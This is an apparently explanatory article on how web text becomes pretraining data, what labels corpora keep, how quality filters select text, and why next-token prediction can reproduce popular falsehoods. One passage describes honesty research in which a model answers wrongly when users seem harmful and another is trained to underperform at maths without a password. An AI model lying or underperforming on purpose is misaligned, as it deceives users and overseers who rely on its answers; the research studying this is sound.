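# How pretraining data marks, or fails to mark, factual and persuasive text, and what that means for model honesty

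## How web text becomes training data, and what honesty means for a model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers first train it on a pretraining corpus of trillions of words, mostly from the web. The corpus includes trial reports, advertisements, sermons, satire and forum arguments. People who come across one of these online can usually tell what it is from the masthead, the layout or the link they followed, but a model in training gets the words and little else. Researchers disagree about how much this affects the truth and honesty of the model's output, and their disagreement is hard to follow without some idea of how training works.

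Suppose a company sells a food supplement containing "compound X", and its sales page says that compound X improves memory. A research group tests the compound in a trial and publishes a report correctly stating that it does not. Both pages are on the open web, and both enter a pretraining corpus as plain text.

### From page to token

A program called a crawler first collects web text by following links and saving a copy of every page it reaches. Many corpora start from the archives of Common Crawl, a foundation that crawls the web and gives the results away. Paris, Nagel and colleagues (2026) report in *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* that one such crawl collected 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts in two weeks.

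Most of a saved page is code, such as menus, scripts and layout instructions, so the next step is extraction, in which software strips the code and keeps the text. In the August archive, the raw pages take up 84.78 tebibytes when compressed, and the text that Common Crawl extracts from them takes up 5.84, or about 7 per cent as much. Extraction also removes visual cues, such as the journal's logo on the trial report and the starburst graphics on the sales page.

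Developers of leading commercial models publish little about what they do next. The Allen Institute for AI published nearly everything about Olmo 3, a family of open models, and the paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives counts for each step. The developers began with 104 Common Crawl archives holding 252.6 billion documents. After extracting the text, they removed pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, pages that were too short, too long, or full of symbols or repetition, pages with stock spam phrases, and pages that a language classifier did not recognise as English. That left 38.8 billion documents.

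The team then removed duplicates, which arise because crawlers visit the same sites repeatedly and sites copy one another. It first compared short fingerprints of the documents and deleted exact copies, which made up 67 per cent of the pool. In a second pass, it removed near-copies, such as the same article under two different headers, and kept the most recently crawled version. In a third, it removed long strings of text that recurred across the corpus. This left 9.7 billion documents.

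Deduplication compares wording, so it does little to stop a popular claim from appearing many times in the corpus. If two hundred shops paste the same paragraph about compound X into their sites, about one copy survives, but if each shop makes the same claim in its own words, all two hundred paragraphs can survive.

Two small classifiers then sorted the remaining pages, one by topic and the other by "quality". The team trained the quality classifier on good examples from collections of chatbot conversations and a set of questions with plain-language explanations, and on ordinary examples from a general web corpus. "Quality" here therefore means, roughly, resemblance to a helpful answer. Ettinger and colleagues dropped low-scoring pages and repeated the best-scoring ones up to seven times. A fluent sales page that explains how compound X supposedly acts on the brain could score rather well.

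The final mixture came to 5.93 trillion tokens. Web pages supplied 76.1 per cent of it and academic PDFs another 13.6 per cent, while Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supplied 0.04 per cent. Other teams make different choices at each step, but *FLUX* (2026), a paper on preparing such data, says that existing Common Crawl pipelines share largely the same core design. *CORTEX* (2026) compares its own pipeline with four well-known ones and reports that none of the four extracts metadata such as publication dates.

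The last step is to turn the text into numbers. A tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each distinct token a number. In Olmo 3's web pool, 36.5 trillion bytes of text became 8.14 trillion tokens, so a token covers about four and a half characters of English on average. A common word like "memory" may well be a single token, while an unusual chemical name takes several.

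### The training loss

During pretraining the model receives a stretch of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The text itself supplies the right answer, namely the token that did come next. A single number, the loss, measures how badly the predictions went:

L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 to N

Here N is the number of tokens, xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model assigned to that token given the ones before it. The loss is the average of minus log p. With natural logarithms, a token assigned a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, one assigned a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6, and one predicted with certainty adds nothing. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss, and repeats this across the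 whole corpus.

The formula contains only the text and the probabilities, with no term for truth. If the corpus includes the sentence "the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon", training raises its probability by the same procedure it applies to a correct sentence about the Moon's distance.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) treat hallucinations, meaning plausible but false statements from a model, as classification errors. They argue that if incorrect statements cannot be distinguished from facts, ordinary statistical pressure will cause a pretrained model to produce some incorrect statements. According to earlier work summarised in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), a false continuation can even be more probable than the correct one, particularly where the correct fact is rare in the corpus or writers express it inconsistently.

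Kalai and colleagues' argument depends heavily on its "if", though. The loss has no term for truth, but it has no term for grammar either, and models still learn grammar well because it helps them predict text. Truth may help too, but we can't tell from the formula alone.

Pretraining yields a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. It may answer a question, or it may add four more questions as if completing an exam paper. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. For Olmo 3's assistants, this meant training on example responses, then on pairs of better and worse responses, and finally by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. The boundary between the two stages is blurred, since Ettinger and colleagues had already mixed instructions and worked reasoning into the later part of base training. Developing the base model took over 90 per cent of the computation.

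### What a corpus could mark

A label added to each of the compound X pages before training could record whether the page's claim is true, what the writer was trying to do, or who the writer was. People confuse these because they often go together. For example, a vendor writes to sell, and sales copy has a poor reputation for accuracy.

A text's publisher, its purpose, its author's sincerity and its truth can easily vary independently. The vendor's page may be accurate about the price and the ingredients, and its author may sincerely believe that compound X works after taking it for years. A respected journal can publish a trial that later turns out to be wrong, and the same pharmacologist can write both trial reports and advertising copy. The labels would also take very different amounts of work. A web address often identifies the publisher, but guessing the writer's purpose requires some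 reading, and somebody has to run the trial to label the claim itself true or false.

Here, persuasive text means text written to change what readers believe or do, whether or not it is accurate. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) define it more by its means, as writing that uses rhetorical techniques to influence audiences. The two definitions usually cover the same texts, but a text can be meant to persuade even when its techniques are hard to see. Modzelewski and colleagues had language models rewrite persuasive passages to make the persuasion subtler while keeping the content the same. When language models then tried to identify the persuasive texts, their F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was about 20 per cent lower on average than for the human-written originals. This suggests that a careful writer's purpose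 will be hard to infer from the text.

### Persuasion without falsehood

Removing falsehoods from a corpus may not remove the problem of persuasive text, because selected facts can also persuade. *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts* (Allen, Tohidi and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised experiment that used language models to write articles with a positive or negative frame, based on selected facts, exaggerations or fabrications. The experiment measured participants' feelings and opinions after reading.

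Lying had a large effect. It was no larger, however, than the effect of selectively presenting factual statements taken from mainstream news coverage.

CSSLab's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), from the Computational Social Science Lab at the University of Pennsylvania, describes what appears to be the same experiment under an earlier title. The researchers built the articles from facts and quotations in real news stories and recruited 503 participants online, though the later version may use a different sample. With about 500 participants, the experiment could easily miss a modest advantage for lying, so "no larger" does not mean "exactly equal". The point about persuasion requires only that accurate statements, suitably chosen, can move opinion a good deal, and the experiment supports that.

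Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* describes research by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand on Facebook posts about COVID-19 vaccines. Factual but vaccine-sceptical content, such as an accurate article about a rare death after vaccination, discouraged more people overall from getting vaccinated than "fake news" did. The overall effect depends on how many people see a post as well as how strongly it affects each of them, so this comparison doesn't show which kind of post is more convincing to a given reader.

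The persuasiveness of a text doesn't reliably indicate whether it is true or false. *Truth Wins* reports four experiments with people and language models (4,607 participants, counting both) in which messages created to be true persuaded better than messages created to be false. Setionago (2026), in *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation*, presents this as a challenge to the belief that misinformation naturally spreads better. But when Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025), in *Why Don't People Lie More?*, had people record true and false video messages about news events, the senders wrongly expected their true messages to be more believable. The tasks differ, and both findings may be right. Neither gives a curator reason to treat convincing text as false.

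A perfect fact-checker, working through the corpus sentence by sentence, would pass an article made of carefully selected facts, while a tool that detected persuasion perfectly would flag both the compound X sales page and an accurate leaflet urging people to get vaccinated.

### Truthfulness and honesty

Truthfulness and honesty, two properties people ask of a model, differ in a similar way. A truthful model asserts what is true, while an honest one asserts what it believes, with the confidence it has. An honest speaker can be wrong, as biology textbook writers were for some thirty years when they gave the human chromosome number as 48. They believed a count from the 1920s, until better techniques showed in the 1950s that the number was 46.

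A speaker can also mislead while believing every word he says. Suppose a prospective tenant asks about damp, and the landlord, who knows the flat is damp, truthfully replies that he had the walls repainted last month. PsyPost, reporting on research led by Todd Rogers of Harvard University, calls this paltering, which means making truthful statements to create a mistaken impression. The landlord counts as dishonest only if "asserting" covers what he means the tenant to conclude. It should, because otherwise an article of selected facts, written by someone who knows that the overall picture is false, would count as honest.

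Definitions for language models tend to be narrower, because researchers need definitions they can test. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false when it generates it. This covers a plain lie but not the landlord's case. Applying the definition also requires a way to find out what a model believes. For one test, the researchers collected multiple-choice questions that Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model made by Anthropic, answered correctly when the wording was neutral and incorrectly when the wording implied that the user intended harm. They counted the wrong answers as lies, since the model could evidently produce the right ones.

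In another, less clear case, Wang and colleagues trained a model to do badly at mathematics unless the prompt contained a password. They concede that the model might believe its wrong answers, or that "belief" might be too fraught a notion to apply to it. They think the evidence favours calling the answers lies, but they don't call it definitive.

Researchers can also study a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They test what information the activations carry by training a simple classifier on them, called a probe. They train a truth probe on the activations for statements that people have labelled true or false.

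An assistant might tell a user that compound X improves memory because it learned the claim from sales pages and has no contrary information. In that case it is honest but mistaken, like the textbook writers, and more training on honesty would not correct the mistake. If it instead answers correctly under neutral questioning and endorses the supplement only when the user seems keen to buy, its beliefs about compound X are accurate and the fault lies in what it asserts.

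## What training corpora record about genre, source and truth

Open pretraining corpora usually keep the web address of each page, and some add a genre label or quality score that a classifier predicts from the text. None of the best-known corpora records whether a page is true. The addresses, labels and scores are stored in separate fields of the data files and are normally left out of the text used to train the model.

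The best-documented corpora are HPLT, from a group of mostly European universities; FineWeb, from the company Hugging Face; Dolma, from the Allen Institute for AI; and C4, which Google researchers released in 2019. More generally, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the provenance of pretraining data as often "complex, layered, and opaque".

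### What survives extraction

Suppose the vendor of compound X, a supplement, pays a news site to run an article about it. On screen, the article has a headline, a byline, a date and the words "Sponsored content". *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues, 2025) describes how such pages are processed for HPLT v2, the second version of the corpus.

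One program copies the page's code out of the crawl archive and saves a few facts about the page, including its web address, its location in the archive, its content type and a timestamp. The timestamp gives the time of the crawl, so if the news site published the article in 2012 and a crawler fetched it in 2018, the record has 2018. Burchell and colleagues list neither the author nor the publication date among the saved facts.

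Another program, Trafilatura, then extracts the main text and discards the rest of the page, known as "boilerplate". Burchell and colleagues set it to leave out tables and reader comments too. They also turned off a fallback method that would have kept more documents, because it left most of the boilerplate in. The extracted text took up one fifteenth as much space as the page code.

The words "Sponsored content" often come from the site's template, along with the menu and the cookie notice, so Trafilatura may well discard them. It may well discard the byline and the date too. FineWeb's developers also used Trafilatura, according to *GneissWeb* (2025), a paper on a corpus derived from FineWeb.

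C4 is more likely to remove short notices. One of its rules keeps only lines that end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop, and "Opinion", "Sponsored content", "By Jane Smith" and "Retracted" normally end without one. FineWeb's developers adopted C4's other rules but not this one. Some corpora also drop every line that contains the word "javascript", which *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) cites as an example of filtering that sometimes discards valuable text.

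Burchell and colleagues found a substantial amount of boilerplate left in HPLT v2 after cleaning, particularly from Wikipedia and blogging platforms. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (Johnson, Ash and colleagues, 2026) reports that web pages in Dolma often include navigation menus and lists of unrelated items. Some opinion, sponsorship or retraction notices must also get through. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many do, so the claim that extraction strips them is inferred from how the extraction rules work.

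Even a perfect text extractor can miss that an article is satirical or has been retracted. A satirical site may be labelled as satire only on its "about" page, leaving no notice in the article itself. Journals add retraction notices after publication, so copies crawled earlier lack them. HPLT v2 removes near-duplicates only within each crawl, so an old copy without the notice can remain in the corpus alongside a newer one that has it. The Olmo 3 team kept the most recently crawled version of near-identical pages, which should favour the corrected one. Some journals publish the retraction as a short separate page, which the cleaned version of HPLT v2 would exclude if it were under 500 characters.

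Leaving out tables and comments can also remove evidence. If the trial report on compound X gives its results in a table, the corpus includes only the prose around the table. The corpus also loses the comments on the vendor's page from customers who said the pills did nothing for them.

The web address is usually the best-preserved metadata in a training corpus, and it can be a good guide to genre. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, collected 1.95 million articles from American school newspapers and inferred each article's category from its address. On many newspaper sites, "/opinion/" in the address gives the same information as the opinion label above the headline.

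### Stored labels and visible labels

HPLT publishes its corpus in files with one document per line. Each line holds the text, with the web address, timestamp and any labels in separate fields. A training program normally uses only the text field.

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) states that preprocessing systematically discards a document's source, author, timestamp and topic tags. Yet the corpus it uses, FineWeb-Edu, includes a URL and a quality score for every document. The contradiction is only apparent, because the corpus stores this information but conventional pretraining doesn't give it to the model.

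A developer can still use a stored label to decide how often the model sees a document. Ignoring differences in length, the training loss then becomes a weighted average:

L = Σ w(ℓ_d) · L_d / Σ w(ℓ_d), summed over documents d

Here L_d is the loss on the text of document d, ℓ_d is its stored label, and w is the weight the developer gives to documents with that label. A weight of zero removes the document, while a weight of seven repeats it seven times, as the Olmo 3 team did with its highest-scoring pages. The label changes only the weight, so if a developer halves the weight of advertisements, the model learns from fewer of them but still has to recognise the remaining ones by their wording. A developer can make the label visible to the model by placing it in the training text, as Fan and colleagues did in their experiments by putting the address or the score before each document.

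### How a classifier assigns a genre

Publishers' own notices don't reliably survive text extraction, so HPLT's genre labels come from a classifier that reads the extracted text. The labels follow a corpus-linguistics scheme named after the Corpus of Online Registers of English (CORE), where "register" is the linguists' word for genre. *Explaining Classes through Word Attribution* (2021) describes the corpus as nearly 50,000 web texts with genre annotations. *Beyond the English Web* (2021) describes an earlier form of the scheme, with eight main genres and about 30 sub-genres. The form behind HPLT v2 has nine main genres and 25 sub-genres.

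Persuasive text falls mainly into two of the nine genres. "Informational persuasion" covers advertisements and commercial sites, and "opinion" covers reviews, opinion blogs and sermons. The scheme sorts texts by situation and purpose, so it does not record whether they are accurate. The false sales page for compound X and an accurate page selling reading glasses would both count as informational persuasion. A reliable news report and an invented one would both count as news, a sub-genre of "narrative".

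The classifier's developers started with XLM-RoBERTa, a language model that covers 100 languages, and trained it further on web pages that people had labelled by genre. The resulting multi-label classifier gives each genre its own score between 0 and 1 instead of choosing one genre. An English page receives every label that scores at least 0.4. If a page about supplements scores 0.7 for informational persuasion, 0.45 for informational description and less than 0.1 for everything else, it receives the first two labels, and linguists call it a hybrid. If every score is below 0.4, the page receives no label. HPLT also stores the scores, so anyone can apply a higher or lower threshold.

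Burchell and colleagues report an F1 score of 77 per cent on the five languages in the classifier's training data and 66 per cent on eleven others. These averages pool all labelling decisions, so common genres count for more than rare ones. Much of the error may come from pages that are hard to label, since people also disagree about many pages and earlier work on English web genres reached nearly human-level performance. The remaining errors probably aren't random. If subtle persuasion is harder to detect, as the experiments with rewritten passages suggest, the commercial pages mislabelled as informational description will tend to be those that read most like neutral information.

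In the English part of HPLT v2, 23.6 per cent of documents have more than one label and 2.5 per cent have none. The largest single-label group is informational description, at 27.1 per cent of all documents, followed by narrative at 18.1, informational persuasion at 10.8, interactive discussion at 6.5 and opinion at 5.4. A document with more than one label is not necessarily mislabelled, since many sh
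ops publish pages that explain how memory works and then offer a discount.

The next release still has genre labels, although not for every language, according to *HPLT 3.0* (2025).

### Training on one genre at a time

Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, used the HPLT v2 labels to find out what each genre contributes to a model. They estimated how many English tokens of each genre the corpus contains, then trained a separate model on each. The table gives their estimates and the average benchmark accuracy of each finished model.

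| Training text | Typical contents | Tokens available (billions) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational description | Wikis, information sites | 695 | 43.7 |
| Narrative | News, blogs | 545 | 44.1 |
| Informational persuasion | Advertisements, commercial sites | 421 | 39.3 |
| Opinion | Opinionated texts, sermons | 416 | 44.7 |
| Interactive discussion | Forums | 314 | 43.1 |
| Machine translation | Machine-translated pages | 306 | 37.4 |
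| How-to instructions | Recipes, instructions | 100 | 44.7 |
| Spoken | Interviews, speeches | 32 | 42.2 |
| Lyrical | Song lyrics, poems | 20 | 35.8 |
| News (sub-genre of narrative) | News articles | 404 | 41.8 |
| Description (sub-genre of informational description) | Descriptions of a thing or person | 781 | 45.2 |
| Instructions and description (hybrid) | Pages with both labels | 70 | 46.5 |
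| Unsorted sample of the corpus | All of the above | n/a | 45.7 |

Categories can overlap, so the token counts are not shares of a whole, and adding them up may count some documents twice. Oddly, the sub-genre "description" has 781 billion tokens, while its parent genre has only 695 billion. Perhaps the parent figure leaves out hybrids and the sub-genre figure includes them, but Myntti and colleagues don't explain it. The counts are good enough for rough comparisons. Advertisements and commercial sites supply about three-fifths as much text as informational description, and so does opinion.

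Every model had 1.71 billion parameters and trained on up to 100 billion tokens. Where a genre had less text than that, the researchers repeated it, so the model for spoken text went through its data about three times. They worked from a version of the corpus without HPLT's final cleaning, because the cleaning rules might have removed more of one genre than of another. They then tested the models on nine standard benchmarks:

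- HellaSwag asks for the most sensible ending to a paragraph.
- WinoGrande asks what a pronoun refers to.
- PIQA covers everyday physical tasks.
- SIQA covers social situations.
- CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA test general knowledge and simple reasoning.
- ARC Easy and ARC Challenge contain school science questions.
- MMLU has questions from 57 fields, such as anatomy and politics.

The model trained on opinion did surprisingly well, coming third among the twelve genre-specific models, nearly level with the one trained on how-to instructions. Myntti and colleagues rank it fourth because they also count the model trained on the unsorted sample. The news model came ninth and the commercial persuasion model tenth, ahead of only machine translation and lyrics. On ARC Challenge, the commercial persuasion model did worse than guessing.

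Mixtures scored higher still. A blend of instructions and description averaged 46.6 per cent, and replacing a quarter of it with opinion raised the average to 47.5, about a point above a model trained on FineWeb. Adding narrative, forums and finally spoken text lowered the average to 46.5. Myntti and colleagues trained only one model on each dataset, so differences of a point may be partly due to chance. The gap of more than five points between opinion and commercial persuasion is much harder to attribute to chance.

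None of the nine benchmarks measures honesty. The opinion model was strongest on pronouns, social situations and common sense, perhaps because people often explain their actions in reviews and personal essays. ARC and MMLU have factual answers, but the models averaged just under 30 per cent on MMLU, where guessing among four options gives 25. A model could improve on all nine benchmarks while telling more users that compound X works. The experiment gives developers a reason to keep sermons and reviews in the corpus, but it does not show how those texts affect a model's truthfulness.

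Classifying the documents in HPLT v2 by genre took 36,700 hours of GPU time, and training each of Myntti and colleagues' small models took about 10,750. A developer can therefore label a corpus of some eight trillion tokens with the compute needed to train three or four small experimental models.

### Variation inside a genre

Unlike CORE, WebOrganizer, a pair of classifiers that developers use to sort web text, assigns every document one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, which gives 576 combinations. The formats include tutorials, user reviews, personal blogs and documentation, so a review of compound X might be labelled "health" and "user review". That is more than most corpora record, but two reviews with the same labels can affect a reader very differently if one lists the ingredients and the price and the other tells how the writer's father began to recognise his grandchildren again.

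Johnson and colleagues measured this sort of difference in Dolma. They scored passages on twelve features of narrative, including how far the text follows one character's point of view, how central emotion and conflict are, how much sensory detail it has, and how often one event causes or enables the next. People annotated 400 passages, and a language model labelled 25,000 more. The researchers trained two small classifiers on the model's labels and ran them on about 13 million passages from 3.7 million documents.

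They compared the spread of narrative feature scores within each category to the spread in the whole sample, where 1 means the two are equal. The average was 0.96 within a source, 0.92 within a topic and 0.89 within a format, so knowing a document's format narrows the spread by only about a tenth. Documentation is fairly uniform, at 0.31, and Wikipedia varies less than most sources, at 0.68. Text from the forum site Reddit varies more than the whole sample, at 1.09.

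The sample deliberately over-represents narrative, so it can't be used to estimate how much of Dolma consists of stories. Johnson and colleagues also didn't train models to test what effect the stories have. But they showed that narrative varies widely within the categories developers use to choose data, and that current curation doesn't measure or correct for this variation. For example, a developer who gives more weight to user reviews will get both price lists and stories about grandchildren, in unknown proportions.

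### What quality filters select

Of the labels in common use, quality scores probably have the largest effect, because they determine which text enters the corpus. The developers of FineWeb-Edu, for example, had Llama 3, a language model from Meta, rate some 450,000 web pages from 0 (not educational) to 5 (highly educational). They then trained a much smaller classifier to predict those ratings, since running the large model over the whole web would have cost too much. A threshold of 3 keeps 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, and a threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion. Developers still use the score; the small model in *IMU-1* (2026) trained on web pages scoring above 2.75 in the first stage and above 3.2 in the second.

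An educational score might work as a rough truth filter, though nobody designed it as one. According to *Predictive Data Selection* (2025), FineWeb-Edu overrepresents pages from Britannica, the science news site Phys.org and the US National Library of Medicine, which hosts biomedical papers. These sites make fewer factual errors than the average web page, or at least have people who check for them. The filter behind DCLM, another open corpus, favors text resembling helpful answers and selects more from Reddit and question-and-answer sites. In a comparison in *SmolLM2* (2025), models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on ARC and MMLU, and models trained on DCLM did better on HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA.

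But the educational score also depends on presentation. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information and change only the format. The mean FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores from two similar Nvidia classifiers rose even more. Depending on the classifier, 5 to 7 per cent of the documents moved from below the threshold of 3 to above it.

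A language model can slightly change a document's content when rewriting it, so style may not explain the whole rise in scores. But average scores rose in all 26 subject areas that the researchers checked. People who rated 100 documents by the same criteria gave scores that were, on average, 0.77 points lower than the language model's. The researchers had chosen documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the typical gap may be smaller. Still, rewriting the compound X page as an encyclopaedia entry would improve its chances of getting into the corpus, even if the vendor ran no trials.

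Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, give a mathematical account of why such filters behave this way. They study classifiers that learn to tell a small set of good examples from ordinary web text. If the classifier does this as well as possible, the score of a page x is:

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

In this formula, p_good(x) is the probability of the page among the good examples and p_web(x) is its probability in ordinary web text. A page three times as probable among the good examples as in ordinary web text scores 0.75. Being true raises a page's score only to the extent that true pages make up a larger share of the good examples than of ordinary web text, and the same applies to having long sentences or an impersonal tone.

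The researchers also tested whether the scores measure quality. They reason that if they did, a model trained on clean text should predict even messy text better than a model trained on the messy text itself, because clean text is easier to learn from. They found this pattern when they mixed clean and messy documents themselves, but not when a classifier selected the data. They conclude that what these filters measure is closer to similarity of style or subject than to quality. The filters do improve benchmark results, which is why developers keep using them.

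### Whether quality scores track factuality

Gururangan and colleagues tested the connection with factuality directly. They rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for its 2020 model GPT-3, training a classifier to tell a random sample of Common Crawl apart from books, Wikipedia and pages linked on Reddit. They then ran it on about 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual reporting and 7,700 from outlets rated low.

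The scores of the two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.085), and many articles from unreliable outlets scored high. With samples of this size, a gap of about two percentage points between the cumulative distributions would have been statistically significant if the articles were independent. They aren't fully independent, because many share an outlet, so the test could have missed a modest difference. But a filter that screened out unreliable news would have produced a far larger one.

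Topic affected the filter's scores much more. In school newspapers, opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 percentage points higher than pieces about food, after allowing for length and style. Gururangan and colleagues also scored 12,100 essays from an English-language examination. The filter's scores were only weakly related to the examiners' marks but strongly related to the essay question. The highest-scoring essays answered a question about whether advertisements make products seem better than they are.

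That result concerns one old filter and one kind of text. The more recent studies of style didn't use factuality ratings, and a filter that favours Britannica might do better than GPT-3's did. Until somebody repeats the news test on a current filter, the safest reading is that filtering by quality score removes a lot of junk but doesn't ensure that the remaining text is true. Human checks don't fill the gap either. Burchell and colleagues asked native and other speakers to inspect samples of HPLT v2 in 22 languages and flag pornography, unnatural text and text in the wrong language.

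### Reliability ratings outside the corpora

Organisations already compile reliability ratings for other purposes, mostly for news sites. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026) uses a list of 11,520 news domains whose scores combine six existing databases. It treats domains scoring below 0.33 as unreliable and those scoring above 0.66 as reliable. *CRED-1* (2026) merges two lists into one of 2,672 low-credibility domains, with categories such as fake, conspiracy and satire. Since open corpora keep each document's web address, a developer could easily match documents to these lists. Articles from a known satirical site, for example, would gain a satire label that their own text lacks.

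Several thousand domains are few compared with the 40.2 million hosts in a single Common Crawl archive, but a small number of sites can supply most of the text. Gururangan and colleagues found that 1 per cent of domains supplied 75 per cent of the documents in an open copy of the Reddit-linked pages that OpenAI used for GPT-2. A list of large news sites could therefore cover much more of a corpus than its length suggests.

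The ratings also apply to whole sites, so correct football results on an unreliable site get a low score and a reliable newspaper's mistakes get a high one. Most of the web has no rating. A small supplement shop and a medical journal would probably appear on neither list, so a developer who looked up both compound X pages would find no rating for either.

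## The view that prediction teaches what text sounds like, not what is true

Many researchers think next-token prediction teaches a model what people tend to write, without specifically teaching it what is true. On this view, a model answers correctly when the correct answer is also the usual one, and it repeats popular mistakes just as readily.

### The argument from form

The most ambitious argument for the view concerns meaning. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language:

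M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, the things speakers want to get across. M is the set of all pairs (e, i) where a speaker can use the expression e to convey the intent i. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. A text corpus contains expressions without their intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that "a system trained only on form has a priori no way to learn meaning". A larger corpus doesn't help, because it only adds more expressions without their intents.

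Bender and Koller illustrate this with two people stranded on separate islands who chat by undersea telegraph. An octopus that is good at statistics taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, and eventually cuts the cable and impersonates one of the islanders. It can handle small talk. When the other islander describes her new coconut catapult, it can answer "Cool idea, great job!" because similar messages used to get such replies. But when she is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never encountered a stick or a bear. When they gave the bear question to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

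Today's assistants give usable advice about bears. This doesn't quite refute Bender and Koller's argument, because developers also train many assistants on images and on human judgements of their answers, and the argument exempts systems that receive such extra information. But Bender and Koller also argued that an imitator would need to memorise infinitely many replies to keep up with the new things people want to say. That is harder to believe now that language models handle so many new requests.

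Bender and Koller make a concession that matters more for compound X. They imagine a model that learns from all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but never sees a program run. Colleagues pointed out that this code includes unit tests, which specify what a program should output for a given input. Bender and Koller reply that the developer would have to equip the model to recognise them as tests. Ordinary text is full of similar records, though. A trial report records what the researchers gave people and how many words those people then remembered, so the corpus contains records of what happened in the world as well as discussion of it.

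Meaning also differs from truth. Bender and Koller themselves warn against confusing what a speaker intends with the facts, since speakers can be mistaken or lying. The vendor and the researchers who ran the trial mean much the same thing by "improves memory". A model could understand both perfectly and still fail to identify which is right, so the claim that prediction doesn't teach what is true needs a separate argument.

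### What a true answer costs in training

That argument comes from the training loss. Suppose a corpus contains 900 sales pages stating that compound X does improve memory and 100 trial reports stating that it does not, all worded differently enough to survive deduplication. The model reaches the point where a page gives its verdict, and nothing in the preceding text indicates which kind of page it is. Treat "does" and "does not" as the only possible continuations, and let q be the probability that the model assigns to "does". Its average loss at this point is:

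L(q) = −0.9 · log₂ q − 0.1 · log₂(1 − q)

Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits, and one bit equals 0.69 on the natural-logarithm scale. The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when 0.9/q = 0.1/(1 − q), or q = 0.9. The model then pays:

L(0.9) = 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.47 bits

A model that assigns 0.95 to the true answer has q = 0.05 and pays:

L(0.05) = 0.9 × 4.322 + 0.1 × 0.074 = 3.90 bits

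The truthful model's loss is about eight times as high, and training will adjust its parameters until it predicts "does" nine times in ten. Excessive confidence in the falsehood also raises the loss, to 0.68 bits at q = 0.99, so the best predictor reproduces the split in the corpus, including the minority. But if the software always picks the most probable continuation, a split of 90 to 10 becomes "does" every time, and the user never sees the minority.

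With 900 trial reports and 100 sales pages, the same calculation would give the truth a probability of 0.9. The view therefore implies that a model will answer correctly wherever most writers are right, presumably including most school science and geography, so a good score on a general-knowledge test is not evidence against the view.

The calculation depends heavily on the lack of clues. If the opening words always revealed which kind of page it was, a model that used them could predict both kinds perfectly and cut its loss to zero. The opposing view starts from that possibility. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, a test of whether models ignore untrustworthy sources, doubt that the clues are very good. They write that models train on "completely undifferentiated and unordered text documents" without metadata. Anything models learn about telling sources apart must therefore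 come mainly from "superficial stylistic cues".

Ahdritz and Kleiman add that a model in training often doesn't process several documents at once, let alone several on the same subject. The sales page and the trial report may be far apart in the training data. To detect that they conflict, the model has to compare the page it is processing with what its parameters already encode, which includes no clear record of where that information came from.

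They proposed this to explain their test results and did not test it separately. "Completely" is also a little strong, because quality filters have already removed or repeated many pages and some bylines survive extraction. Stylistic cues may still be useful. For example, a description of how researchers assigned people to a placebo group is a feature of the text, and most sales pages don't have one.

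### Imitative falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls the errors that the frequency calculation predicts "imitative falsehoods". These are false answers with a high likelihood under the training distribution, or roughly, false answers that people often write. The paper contrasts them with failures to learn, such as GPT-3's answer of 14,812 to 1241 × 123 (the correct product is 152,643). A model that fits its corpus better should make fewer of these failures but more imitative falsehoods, because it reproduces the writers' errors more faithfully.

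TruthfulQA tests this with 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, on subjects such as health, law and superstition. One asks what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The largest GPT-3 model did best when given a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, and 58 per cent of its answers were then true, compared with 94 per cent for a person with internet access. In another family, GPT-Neo/J, the largest model was 17 per cent less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size.

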